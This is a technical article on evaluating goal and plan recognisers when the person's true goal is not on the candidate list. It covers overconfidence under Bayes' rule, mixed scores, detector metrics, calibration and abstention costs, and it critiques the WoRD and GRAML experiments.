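Bayes' rule is harder to interpret in the M-open case. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the main objection as the logical tension in assigning prior probabilities to models that one knows to be false. In practice, however, averaging over false models can still predict better than picking one.

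Huggins and Miller propose resampling the data, typically about 100 times, and averaging the resulting posteriors. This helps with ties, because resamples that favour different models balance out. It doesn't help with A, B and C, because every observed action has the same three likelihoods, so every resample of five actions still gives A a posterior probability of 97%.

Yao and colleagues' method, stacking, weights the models so that their mixture best predicts observations left out of the fitting. This works well for Giordano's coins, since an equal mixture of 0.45 and 0.55 is exactly a fair coin. But no mixture of A, B and C can give an observed action a probability above 0.02, so stacking would put all its weight on A. Both methods improve on the ordinary posterior when several listed models are about equally good, but neither helps in this example, where all the listed models are bad.

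### Why entropy cannot reveal an out-of-set goal

A common-sense safeguard is to let the robot act when the entropy of its posterior is low and ask a question when the entropy is high. Suppose the threshold is 1 bit and the person is pursuing D. The robot would ask after the person's first action, when the entropy is 1.38 bits. From the second action on, it would act as though the goal were A.

No other threshold fixes this. The person pursuing D and the person pursuing A produce identical posteriors at every step, so any rule that uses only the posterior must treat them identically, including rules based on the top goal's probability or its lead over the runner-up. Bobu and colleagues make the same point about robots that keep a full distribution over objectives. Such robots reason about which hypothesis is correct, but not about whether any of them is. A closed test would not expose the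 flaw, because low entropy in such a test usually does mean that the recogniser is right. How overconfident real recognisers become can be measured by removing the true goal from the list.

High entropy is also ambiguous. If the first action suits all three goals equally, the entropy stays at 1.58 bits even though the true goal is on the list, but entropy can also be high because no goal fits. If the recogniser in the example estimated $\beta$ along with the goal, it would fit the actions best by setting $\beta$ to zero, which raises the probability of each observed action to 0.2 under every goal. The posterior would then return to one third for each goal. The posterior spread out in a similar way in the cup-moving experiment when the person's objective was outside the robot's set.

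Evidence that keeps cancelling out can have the same effect. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, where the only hypotheses for the probability of heads are 1/4 and 3/4. The odds are even after every second flip and 3 to 1 in between, however long the sequence gets. A cook who alternates between steps for soup and steps for bread might similarly keep a recogniser from settling on either dish, even though both are on its list.

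### When the nearest listed goal is good enough

Inferring the wrong goal does no harm if it leads to the right decision. When the robot whose list contains only omelettes and pancakes mistakes dumplings for pancakes, it still helps by handing over the flour, but not by pouring milk into it. Whether the nearest goal is good enough therefore depends on the decision, and can change from one step to the next. KL divergence isn't enough to determine this, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how much harm a mistake would do.

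Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. The wrong assumption does no harm when only the curve matters. Similarly, a recogniser can misidentify a dish and still correctly predict the next ingredient.

False confidence matters most when mistakes do serious harm. If the robot maximises expected benefit, it will act on a 57% probability of A when the loss if A is wrong is up to 1.3 times the gain if A is right. At 97%, it would accept a loss of up to 31 times the gain. An evaluation that checks only whether the first decision was acceptable would miss this difference, because A is the top goal in both cases.

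The robot's own actions can also affect the evidence, which breaks one of the conditions of Berk's theorem. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyse a learner with two possible actions and two models of their rewards, both of which may be wrong. In each round the learner picks a model at random according to its current probability and takes the action that model recommends. The result depends on what the data from each action does to the two models:

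- If each action produces data that supports the model recommending it, the learner locks into one of them. Chance and the early data decide which, and it may be the wrong one.
- If one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, that model wins.
- If each action produces data that counts against the model recommending it, the learner switches between the two forever.

Performance is close to the best possible only if the learner settles on a model whose predicted best action is in fact the best one. A learner that keeps switching between models also does worse, because it takes the worse action some of the time. The kitchen robot could easily be in the self-confirming case. If it hands over flour because it expects pancakes, the cook may well use the flour, and the robot will count that as more evidence for pancakes.

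### Why a longer list may not help

Adding more goals to the list only delays this overconfidence if the new goals fit the actions poorly. Suppose the designers add 100 goals to A, B and C, all equally likely beforehand, and each new goal gives each observed action a probability of 0.001. After one action, the probability of A is 15% instead of 57%, which looks suitably cautious. After five actions, it is back at 97%. Each new goal fits 20 times worse than A at every step, and this disadvantage multiplies until it outweighs the number of new goals.

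If the designers add just one goal, E, under which each action has a probability of 0.4, E's posterior probability is 92% after the first action. After five actions, E is 3.2 million times as probable as A. The result depends mainly on how well the best new goal predicts the person's behaviour, not on the length of the list.

Oelrich and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for linear regression. They show that the evidence for one model over another varies more from sample to sample when the two approximate the truth in very different ways. A few widely separated models are therefore highly likely to produce overconfident probabilities, and the researchers prefer a dense set or continuum of models. A short list of clearly distinct goals is convenient for a benchmark, but it has the structure they warn about.

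If D is dumplings and E is ravioli, the robot will be as confident as before and still wrong about the dish. But it will be right about the dough, the filling and the boiling water, which may be all the cook needs from it.

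## How to calculate what a score becomes when some goals are off the list

To predict how a system would score when people sometimes want something that isn't on its list, an evaluator needs to know its accuracy on a closed test, how often people want something unlisted, and how often the system then rejects every listed goal instead of picking one.

### The mixed score

Let $p$ be the share of cases with an out-of-set goal, $a$ the accuracy on cases with a listed goal, and $r$ the share of out-of-set cases that the system rejects. Rejecting a listed goal counts as an error in $a$. The overall share of correct responses is then:

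$$S = (1-p)\,a + p\,r$$

One of the intent classifiers that Larson and colleagues tested was built on the language model BERT and trained with "out-of-scope" as an extra label. It had an $a$ of 96.9% and an $r$ of 40.3%. If 20% of requests are out-of-scope, $S$ is 0.8 × 96.9% + 0.2 × 40.3%, or 85.6%. A system with the same accuracy on listed goals but no way to reject requests has $r = 0$ and scores 77.5%.

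On a graph of $S$ against $p$, each system's score is a straight line from $a$, where every goal is listed, to $r$, where none is. The BERT classifier starts at 96.9% and loses 0.57 points for each percentage point added to $p$. The system that can't reject also starts at 96.9%, but it loses 0.97 points each time and ends at zero. A closed test measures only the starting point, where the two scores are equal.

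If system 1 is better on listed goals and system 2 is better at rejecting, their lines cross at:

$$p^* = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{(a_1 - a_2) + (r_2 - r_1)}$$

Larson and colleagues also tested a BERT classifier that rejects a request when its highest probability is below a threshold. It had an $a$ of 96.2% and an $r$ of 52.3%, so the ranking of the two classifiers reverses when the share of requests that are off the list passes 0.7 / (0.7 + 12.0), or 5.5%.

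| Share of out-of-set cases | Extra label | Threshold | No rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 91.8% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 85.6% | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| 40% | 74.3% | 78.6% | 58.1% |

The 5.5% crossing is a rough estimate. With 4,500 listed test requests, and assuming the two results are independent, the true difference in $a$ could plausibly be between zero and 1.5 points, so the crossing could be anywhere from 0 to 11%. The threshold classifier is still clearly better at 20%.

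The formula also treats $r$ as a fixed property of the system, but $r$ depends on which out-of-set goals people have. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, compared an extra-label classifier with one that lowers its confidence when a request is far from the training examples. On out-of-scope requests from the same domain as the listed ones, the extra-label classifier had higher $a$ and $r$, so it scores higher at every value of $p$. On requests from other domains, its $r was 32.7%, against 71.4% for the other classifier, which scores higher once $p$ exceeds 8.7%.

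Evaluators usually don't know $p$ in advance. *OpenAUC* (2022) makes this objection to a closely related weighted average, and proves that, under mild conditions, a system that accepts every out-of-set case can score higher than one that rejects some. The same can happen with $S$. If removing the extra label raised $a$ from 96.9% to 97.5%, the system without the label would score higher whenever $p$ was below 1.5%. Whether that system is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

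### Correction for chance

An accuracy of 50% is worthless with two candidates and fairly good with 20. The usual correction for $k$ candidates rescales accuracy so that random choice scores zero and a perfect system scores one:

$$a_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses this formula because its questions have different numbers of options. *FactoryBench* (2026), which covers industrial machines, uses it to compare answer formats. The formula turns an accuracy of 50% into 0% with two candidates, 33% with four and 47% with 20. In the goal-recognition results with 10% of actions observed, GPT-4o's precision of 53.3% on Campus becomes about 7%, and the landmark method's 38.0% on Blocks World becomes about 35%.

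If a test includes out-of-set cases, rejecting every case becomes a relevant baseline alongside random choice. A system that does this has $a = 0$ and $r = 1$, so its mixed score equals $p$, or 40% when 40% of the goals are missing from the list.

The correction assumes that a system either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all $k$ candidates. In practice it can often rule some out, and how many depends on how similar they are. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-option reading-comprehension questions, pooling the options of five questions about the same passage into one list of 20 and asking models to match each question with its answer. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Corrected for chance, those scores are 61% and 44%, so the gap narrows but remains. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell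 only from 95.5% to 92.3%.

When the researchers filled the list of 20 with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as it had with the original four options, so length alone did not cause the lower scores. Twenty unrelated candidates can be easier to choose from than four similar ones, and no formula based only on $k$ can correct for that. Changing the list can also reverse the ranking of two systems, so it is safest to compare them on identical lists. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat Google's Gemma 3 12B by 76.6% to 73.1% with four options but lost by 56.2% to 58.3% with the pooled list.

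### Measures for detectors

A detector scores each case by how likely its goal is to be out-of-set, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Its recall is the share of out-of-set cases that trigger an alarm. Its false alarm rate is the share of cases with a listed goal that trigger one. Lowering the threshold increases both.

AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false alarm rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to interpret: the probability that a random out-of-set case scores higher than a random listed one, with ties counting half. A detector no better than chance gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Another common measure, the false alarm rate at 95% recall, is the share of listed cases wrongly flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95%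 of the out-of-set cases.

Two hypothetical detectors show how much these summaries can leave out. Detector X scores 90% of out-of-set cases above every listed case and the other 10% below every listed case. Detector Y scores 10% of listed cases above every out-of-set case and the other 90% below every out-of-set case.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall | Recall at a 5% false alarm rate |
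|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Y | 90% | 10% | 0% |

AUROC doesn't distinguish them, and the other two columns rank them in opposite orders. Metrics can also conflict for real detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of unusual conditions in reinforcement learning, found that AUROC, the false alarm rate at 95% recall and the delay before detection diverged on its harder cases.

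AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold. The false alarm rate at 95% recall does use one, but finding it requires the out-of-set test cases, which a developer won't have before deployment. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that benchmarks often set a new threshold for each set of outliers, while a deployed system must use one for all of them. The paper recommends setting the threshold on listed cases or on separate validation outliers, and then keeping it fixed. In the paper's tests, one image detector with its false alarm rate fixed at 5% missed 4% of the outliers from one collection, 11% from a second and 51% from a third, even though its AUROC on the third was 90%.

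Papers also use "FPR95" for two different quantities. In *OOD-RL-Bench* it is the false alarm rate at 95% recall. Qian and colleagues treat in-scope requests as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of in-scope ones. Detector X has an FPR95 of 100% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

### Why most alarms can be false

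Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if out-of-set goals are rare. Suppose 5% of goals are out-of-set, recall is 80% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Out of 2,000 people, 100 have an out-of-set goal and the detector catches 80 of them. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the other 1,900, which is 95 people. Only 80 of the 175 alarms are right, or 46%. In general:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{p \cdot \text{recall}}{p \cdot \text{recall} + (1-p) \cdot \text{false alarm rate}}$$

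With the same detector, the share of alarms that are right is 80% if $p$ is 20% and 14% if $p$ is 1%. Recall, false alarm rate and AUROC don't reflect this difference, because they don't change with $p$ as long as the cases of each kind stay the same. For 90% of alarms to be right at $p = 5\%$ with the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. A test set in which half the goals are out-of-set will make the alarms look far more reliable than they would be in a kitchen where one dish in 20 is new.

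That may not matter much if an alarm only leads to a short question. Larson and colleagues say they report recall because a false alarm leads the user to try again, whereas a missed out-of-scope request gets a completely wrong response.

### Calibration and selective accuracy

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A closed test can check this only for listed goals. Suppose that when the goal is listed, a recogniser's answers with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time, and that it reports this confidence just as often when the goal is out-of-set. If 5% of people have an out-of-set goal, its answers with 97% confidence are right 92% of the time, and if 20% do, they are right 78% of the time. Calibration therefore has to be measured on a mix of cases similar to the mix in actual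 use.

Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among the cases a system answers, and it means little without the abstention rate. For example, a test has 1,000 cases, including 100 that are out-of-set, meaning the person's goal is not on the list. A system abstains on 300 cases and answers 700. Of its answers, 640 are correct, 30 name the wrong goal when the right one is listed, and 30 are for out-of-set cases. Its selective accuracy is 91.4% at 30% abstention. Without the 100 out-of-set cases, the same behaviour would give 95.5% at 26% abstention.

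Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that a score at one fixed abstention rate is useful for describing a particular application, but that methods should be compared using a summary over all rates. The most common summary averages the error rate among answered cases over all abstention rates. They show that this gives too much weight to high-confidence errors, because an error at the top of the confidence ranking is counted at every rate. Their alternative divides the errors by all cases, answered or not, and it changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. They also caution that measures such as the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, mix calibration with the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

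### Costs of wrong actions and needless questions

The mixed score counts a wrong action and a needless abstention as equally bad. Eltahir and colleagues published enough detail to separate the two. They deleted two of the five correct answers from each pooled list, so that 40% of the questions had no answer, and allowed the models to reply "none". These are the results for three of Google's models:

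| Model | Right, answer listed | Wrong, answer listed | Abstained, answer listed | Answered, answer missing | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.8% | 3.9% | 20.3% | 16.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 27.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 20.1% | 4.6% | 69.8% | 57.3% |

The accuracies in the first column are nearly the same, but the models tend to make opposite errors. Over the whole test, 3.8 Flash answered wrongly 9% of the time and abstained needlessly 12% of the time, while Flash-Lite answered wrongly 40% of the time and abstained needlessly 3% of the time. If the penalty is five points for a wrong answer and one for a needless abstention, the average penalty per question is 0.57 for 3.8 Flash and 2.03 for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite becomes the better choice only if the penalty for a needless abstention is more than 3.3 times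 the penalty for a wrong answer. If only 5% of the answers were missing and the models' rates stayed the same, that threshold would fall to 1.2. Flash-Lite could be the better choice for a system whose mistakes a user can undo with one tap.

The penalty for a wrong action also determines how confident a system should be before it acts. Suppose a right action earns one point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and an abstention earns nothing. Acting then raises the expected score if the probability of being right is above $k/(k+1)$. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from a document collection, sets $k$ to 4, which makes the threshold 80%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, so that with a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

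Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets $k$ to zero, so a system never gains by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It proposes stating the threshold in the instructions so that systems can adapt to it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deliberately leaves the threshold out to measure how products behave by default, which is also a reasonable thing to measure.

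In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) use an objective that gives separate weights to naming the wrong listed class and accepting an outlier, and limits the share of cases that a system may reject. They prove that the best rejection rule depends on both the probability of the top class and how much more typical the input is of outliers than of listed cases, whereas a threshold on the top probability uses only the first.

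Asking a question is usually better than abstaining, but it takes the user some effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks only if the expected benefit of the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange, exceeds the value of acting at once. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. When users could easily correct an action afterwards, the assistant often chose not to ask.

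The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show how many were needed. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) classified 609 questions asked by agents that operate a computer for a user. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

### Measures that join classification and rejection

Reporting accuracy and AUROC separately can hide whether a system gets both parts of a case right. Suppose a classifier names the right goal for 90% of listed cases and is paired with detector Y, which ranks 10% of listed cases above every out-of-set case. Accuracy and AUROC are both 90% whether the detector flags the 10% that the classifier gets wrong or flags cases it gets right.

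*OpenAUC* proposes a measure that distinguishes these. It is the probability that, for a random listed case and a random out-of-set case, the system correctly names the goal in the listed case and gives the out-of-set case the higher score. The first system gets 90% and the second 80%.

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve is older and has a separate point for each threshold. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced it for image recognition. The vertical axis shows the share of known cases that the system both classifies correctly and accepts, which is $a$. The horizontal axis shows the share of unknown cases that it accepts as some known class, which is $1 - r$. (The paper calls this the false positive rate, which is different from the false alarm rate.) Each point therefore gives the $a$ and $r$ needed to calculate a mixed score for any $p$.

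Dhamija and colleagues trained a standard network on handwritten digits and then showed it Devanagari characters as unknowns. When the network accepted 10% of the unknowns, it classified 90% of the digits correctly. With the threshold raised so that it accepted only 1%, it classified 8% of the digits correctly. A version trained to give evenly spread probabilities to unfamiliar characters classified 98% and 96% correctly at the same two acceptance rates, so the two networks look fairly similar at 10% but not at 1%.

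Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it, but *GHOST* (2025) warns that this has the same problem as AUROC, because it combines thresholds that no single system would use together. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) draws the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale, since most applications can tolerate only very few accepted unknowns. It also notes that some methods give so many cases the maximum score that no threshold reaches the low end of that axis. *SmoothOperator* (2026) makes a sensible compromise by reporting both the area and the rate of correct classification when the system accepts 5% of unknowns.

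### What a results table should contain

Systems that describe goals in their own words first need a rule for deciding whether a description matches the true goal. After that, the same table works for all three fields:

- The number of candidates per case, how many of them still fit the evidence on average, and the accuracy corrected for chance.
- $a$ and $r$ in separate columns, with the number of cases behind each. An $r$ of 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 out-of-set cases and 10 points with 100.
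- A separate $r$ for each kind of out-of-set goal, all at the same threshold.
- The errors on listed goals, divided into wrong goals and wrong rejections.
- The threshold and the data used to choose it. Larson and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set in which 3% of requests were out-of-scope, and tested it on a set with 18%.
- The mixed score and the share of alarms that are right at several values of $p$, such as 1, 5 and 20%, with the values at which systems change places. Rows for a system that never rejects and one that always does give the reader something to compare with.
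- The average cost per case for at least two ratios between the cost of a wrong action and that of a needless question.
- The exact output format. When Eltahir and colleagues printed "none of these" as an option beside each question's own choices, Flash-Lite answered 24% of the unanswerable questions instead of 70%, but its needless abstentions rose from 5% to 16%.

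## How to test plan recognition by changing the list of goals

A tester can measure how a plan recognition system handles goals outside its candidate list without recording any new behaviour. Existing benchmarks already pair each sequence of actions with a list of candidate goals, so the tester only has to edit the list. Adding irrelevant goals shows whether they confuse the system when the true goal is still listed. The tester can also delete the true goal to see what the system does when every listed answer is wrong.

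For language models like those in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, the list of goals is part of the prompt. A tester who deletes the true goal must also decide whether to keep the statement that one of the listed goals is correct.

### The WoRD experiments

Anschel and Keren (2026) ran both tests in *WoRD*. WoRD infers which destination a person, vehicle or robot is moving towards from noisy measurements of its position. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that here learns to turn random noise into realistic trajectories like those it was trained on. For each destination on the list, WoRD generates 50 trajectories that lead there and steers them towards the positions observed so far. It then calculates how probable the observations would be along each trajectory and averages the 50 results to get the destination's likelihood. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to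 turn the likelihoods into probabilities over the list.

The two tests compare WoRD with three simpler recognisers:

- OWR runs a separate Kalman filter for each destination. A Kalman filter tracks a moving object by combining predictions from equations of motion with noisy measurements. OWR's reference paths come from a motion model that somebody wrote by hand.
- The particle filter works like OWR but represents each hypothesis as a cloud of sampled positions instead of a single bell curve.
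- The naive baseline looks only at the distance and heading to each destination and ignores the path so far.

OWR was already overconfident in ordinary closed tests. On recordings of pedestrians at German intersections, it picked the right exit at 31% of time steps and assigned a probability of at least 0.92 to a wrong exit at 48%. The figures for WoRD were 66% and 17%.

Anschel and Keren edited the list of goals only in a much simpler simulated world, a 10-metre square with a round obstacle in the middle. The agent starts near the bottom and goes to one of two destinations near the top, 4 metres apart. The layout is symmetrical, so the two destinations mirror each other.

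#### Irrelevant candidates

The researchers added two or six candidate destinations away from the paths to the two real ones. In the table, confidence is the probability of the top candidate, and the third column shows the published accuracy after the usual correction for chance.

| Candidates | WoRD's accuracy | Corrected for chance | Mean confidence | Wrong with confidence of at least 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
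| 2 | 93% | 86% | 0.91 | 0% |
| 4 | 82% | 76% | 0.63 | 24% |
| 8 | 75% | 71% | 0.60 | 30% |

Anschel and Keren present the falling confidence as a strength, because it warns a robot that relies on WoRD when accuracy drops. They contrast it with the baselines that use a hand-written motion model, which kept a confidence of 1.0. This comparison favours WoRD less than it seems to, because the true goal is still on the list and the new candidates are irrelevant, so adding them would not change an ideal recogniser's results. A confidence of 1.0 is a fault only if the baselines were often wrong, and the paper doesn't report their accuracy with the added candidates. WoRD also became underconfident, since it was right 82% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.63.

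The last column is hard to reconcile with the accuracy, because a recogniser can't be confidently wrong more often than it is wrong. With four candidates, WoRD's error rate is 18% but its rate of confident errors is 24%. With eight, the rates are 25% and 30%. The two columns must cover different cases or use different definitions, or one contains a mistake. If confident errors did rise from zero to 24%, that rise matters most to a user, and the fall in average confidence hides it.

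Candidates far from the path are also the easiest to rule out. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the distractor is a place the agent passes close to on its way somewhere else. The test checks whether the model still ranks the true goal above the distractor at the step where the agent is nearest to it. A model trained to represent the agent's mental states did this more often overall than two simpler models, but no model was best under every condition, partly because few episodes qualified.

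Unlike adding irrelevant candidates, adding goals that agents actually pursue changes the behaviour in the test as well as the list. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) compared recognisers on sets of two, four and six goals, each of which was sometimes the true one. With imperfect agents and 10% of the path visible, an older method called GRAQL had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83 with two goals and 0.31 with six. One version of GRAIL went from 0.57 to 0.47, so the ranking of the two methods reversed. GRAQL's scores varied widely between runs, but a test with only two goals would have favoured the method that did worst with six.

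#### The true goal deleted

In the second test, the recognisers had to choose among three candidates, the destination that the agent was not going to and two others off the path. Anschel and Keren ran 200 episodes, 100 for each deleted destination, and reported the probabilities at the final step of the agent's journey. The entropies are in bits, and the maximum for three candidates is 1.58.

| Recogniser | Mean confidence in a wrong goal | Episodes with confidence of at least 0.9 | Mean entropy |
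|---|---|---|---|
| OWR | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Naive | 0.98 | 95% | 0.06 |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% | 0.65 |
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% | 0.84 |

OWR assigned full confidence to a wrong destination in every episode. Bayes' rule predicts this overconfidence when no listed goal fits. OWR's likelihoods differ so much between candidates that the one that fits least badly gets all the probability.

WoRD did much better by the 0.9 cut-off, but that cut-off overstates its advantage. Its mean confidence was 0.80, nearly the same as the particle filter's, and only 3% of its episodes reached 0.9, so at least 45% must have ended at 0.7 or higher. With a cut-off of 0.7, WoRD might do no better than the particle filter. The right cut-off also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong action loses three times as much as a right one gains, the system should act once its confidence reaches 0.75,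 and WoRD's average confidence in a wrong goal is above that.

The table also lacks a control. A robot that rejected every WoRD answer below 0.9 would correctly reject 97% of these out-of-set cases. But with a useless recogniser that never reached 0.9, it would reject all of them. To judge WoRD, a reader needs to know how often it reaches 0.9 at the final step when the true goal is one of three candidates, which the paper doesn't report.

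The first test can't supply it. WoRD's mean confidence was 0.63 with four candidates including the true goal, and 0.80 with three candidates and no true goal, but this difference could come entirely from when confidence was measured. The 0.63 appears to be an average over all time steps, including the early ones when both destinations are still plausible. (The 93% accuracy with two candidates matches a figure that the paper calculates that way.) The 0.80 covers only the final step.

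Anschel and Keren say that WoRD gives no candidate "confident mass when none fits". Bayes' rule can't do that by itself, because it only compares the candidates. WoRD's lower confidence more likely comes from its steering. WoRD bends the trajectories for every candidate towards the observed positions, so even a wrong destination fits the observations fairly well and the likelihoods stay closer together. This would also explain why irrelevant candidates received so much probability in the first test. If this explanation is right, WoRD is less confident in general, and its lower confidence is not a sign that the true goal is missing from the list.

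The result may not carry over to harder settings. The world is symmetrical, so the two deletions are effectively one scenario. The diffusion model was also trained on trajectories to both destinations, so its training data still included the deleted goal. A goal that nobody anticipated would usually be missing from the training data as well as the list.

The pedestrian recordings would allow a more realistic test. Anschel and Keren made the list of exits by clustering the points where people's paths ended, and a cluster needed about five endpoints close together. Places where only one or two people stopped would therefore not be on the list. The people who went there had real goals that the list omitted, so a test could use those goals instead of invented ones.

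### Why dynamic goal recognition is a different test

A separate line of research, called dynamic goal recognition, changes the list of goals over time but doesn't solve this problem, because the recogniser still has to choose from a list it is given. Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *ODGR*, object that recognisers usually need all their goals in advance, and they define a task in which new sets of goals arrive over time. In their example, an observer tries to infer which town a conference visitor will go to, then which attraction in the town, and then which exhibit in the museum, choosing from a new list at each stage. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, let the environment change as well, but they still give the recogniser its list of goals.

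These tests measure how quickly a system can start recognising a new goal after someone adds it to the list. If the kitchen robot's developers add a dumpling recipe to its cookbook, a dynamic recogniser can recognise dumplings without lengthy retraining. If a cook makes dumplings before they add the recipe, the recogniser picks one of the old dishes, as any other recogniser would.

*GRAML* has the most detailed results. It trains a neural network to convert action sequences into vectors, so that sequences leading to the same goal end up close together. For a new list of goals, GRAML needs at least one example sequence per goal. It then compares the observed actions with the examples and returns the goal whose example is most similar, even if the similarity is low.

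The evaluation covered six environments, with five problems in each. Every problem had 3 to 9 active goals, five on average, none of which were used in training. Each active goal was tested as the true goal under eight combinations of how much of the sequence was visible and whether the visible part was an unbroken stretch from the start. That gives 5 × 5 × 8 = 200 cases per environment, all with the true goal on the list. The table compares GRAML's accuracy with that of methods that learn policies by reinforcement learning. Chance accuracy is about 20%.

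| Environment | GRAML, first 30% | Comparison, first 30% | GRAML, full sequence | Comparison, full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid (grid navigation) | 35% | 40% | 82% | 90% |
| PointMaze (continuous maze) | 51% | 50% | 80% | 84% |
| Parking (car) | 43% | 42% | 89% | 71% |
| Panda (robot arm) | 45% | 35% | 92% | 95% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between cases, so GRAML's main advantage is speed. It adapted to a new list of goals in 36 seconds on Parking and 87 seconds on Panda, while the comparison methods all exceeded a two-hour limit. It needed no adaptation time if an expert supplied the example sequences. Accuracy on Parking fell as the number of active goals rose.

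Elhadad and Mirsky also report preliminary results on training time. A policy that can pursue any destination in a maze took about 2 million updates to train. A policy for a single destination took roughly 200,000 to 300,000 updates in one run, but in another it had not converged after 2 million. The general policy took longer to train than the first of these runs, but it needs no further training when the list of goals changes.

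GRAML tested goals that were new to the network but included in the list, while WoRD tested a goal that was familiar from training but had been deleted from the list. Neither evaluation covers a goal that is both unfamiliar and unlisted, such as the cook's goal of making dumplings.

*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source benchmark that creates its test cases from the active goals. A tester could easily adapt the software to withhold one of those goals from the recogniser but still include the sequences that lead to that goal. This would simulate the period between when people start wanting something new and when the developers add it to the list.

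### Missing plans, missing goals and abandoned goals

Researchers know that the assumption is a limitation. Elhadad and colleagues write that GRAIL "assumes a closed, known set of candidate goals" and that recognising goals outside it would require extra tools, such as novelty detection or a way to generate new hypotheses. Anschel and Keren call the assumption WoRD's most restrictive limitation. They point out that the network already accepts any coordinates as a destination, so the remaining problem is to detect when a new candidate is needed.

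In *Agent-Centered Plan and Goal Recognition*, the abstract of a research project, Kaminka explains how the assumption that the observer knows the possible goals became so widespread. Older recognisers relied on a plan library, a collection of known ways to achieve known goals. Ramírez and Geffner's planning approach, introduced in 2009, made the library unnecessary, because a planner can work out a plan for any goal it is given. But somebody still has to supply the goals, so in Kaminka's view this progress reinforced the assumption. The project aims to recognise combinations of known goals, as well as novel goals, which the agent knows but the observer doesn't.

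Because of this history, "incomplete" can refer to different gaps. A library may contain the goal "pancakes" but lack the plan of a cook who whisks the egg whites separately. *Incremental Case-Based Plan Recognition Using State Indices* (Kerkez and Cox, 2001) dealt with gaps in the library by building it up gradually and looking for past situations similar to the current one, so that the recogniser still has evidence to use when it sees an unfamiliar action. The model of the environment can also be incomplete. Pereira studied recognisers that don't know all the preconditions and effects of the actions, but the correct goal was always among the candidates. A good result on either problem is not evidence that a system can handle a missing goal.

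Abandoned goals resemble out-of-set goals more closely. A cook who gives up on pancakes and leaves the kitchen is no longer pursuing anything on the robot's list, although the actions so far still point to pancakes. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, called detecting this an open problem that mattered for real systems, and proposed a solution based on revising the probabilistic model. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) looks for steps that don't contribute to an optimal plan. Such steps could also reveal an out-of-set goal, but a tester should record the two cases separately because the robot should put the flour away if the cook has given up, and ask what the cook is making if the goal isn't on its list.

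In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka distinguish between recognising behaviour known to be suspicious, such as leaving a suitcase in a crowd, and recognising behaviour that is merely anomalous. Recognising suspicious behaviour requires a list of threats, while recognising anomalies requires a good description of normal behaviour and can in principle flag a threat that nobody has listed.

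### A protocol for deleting goals

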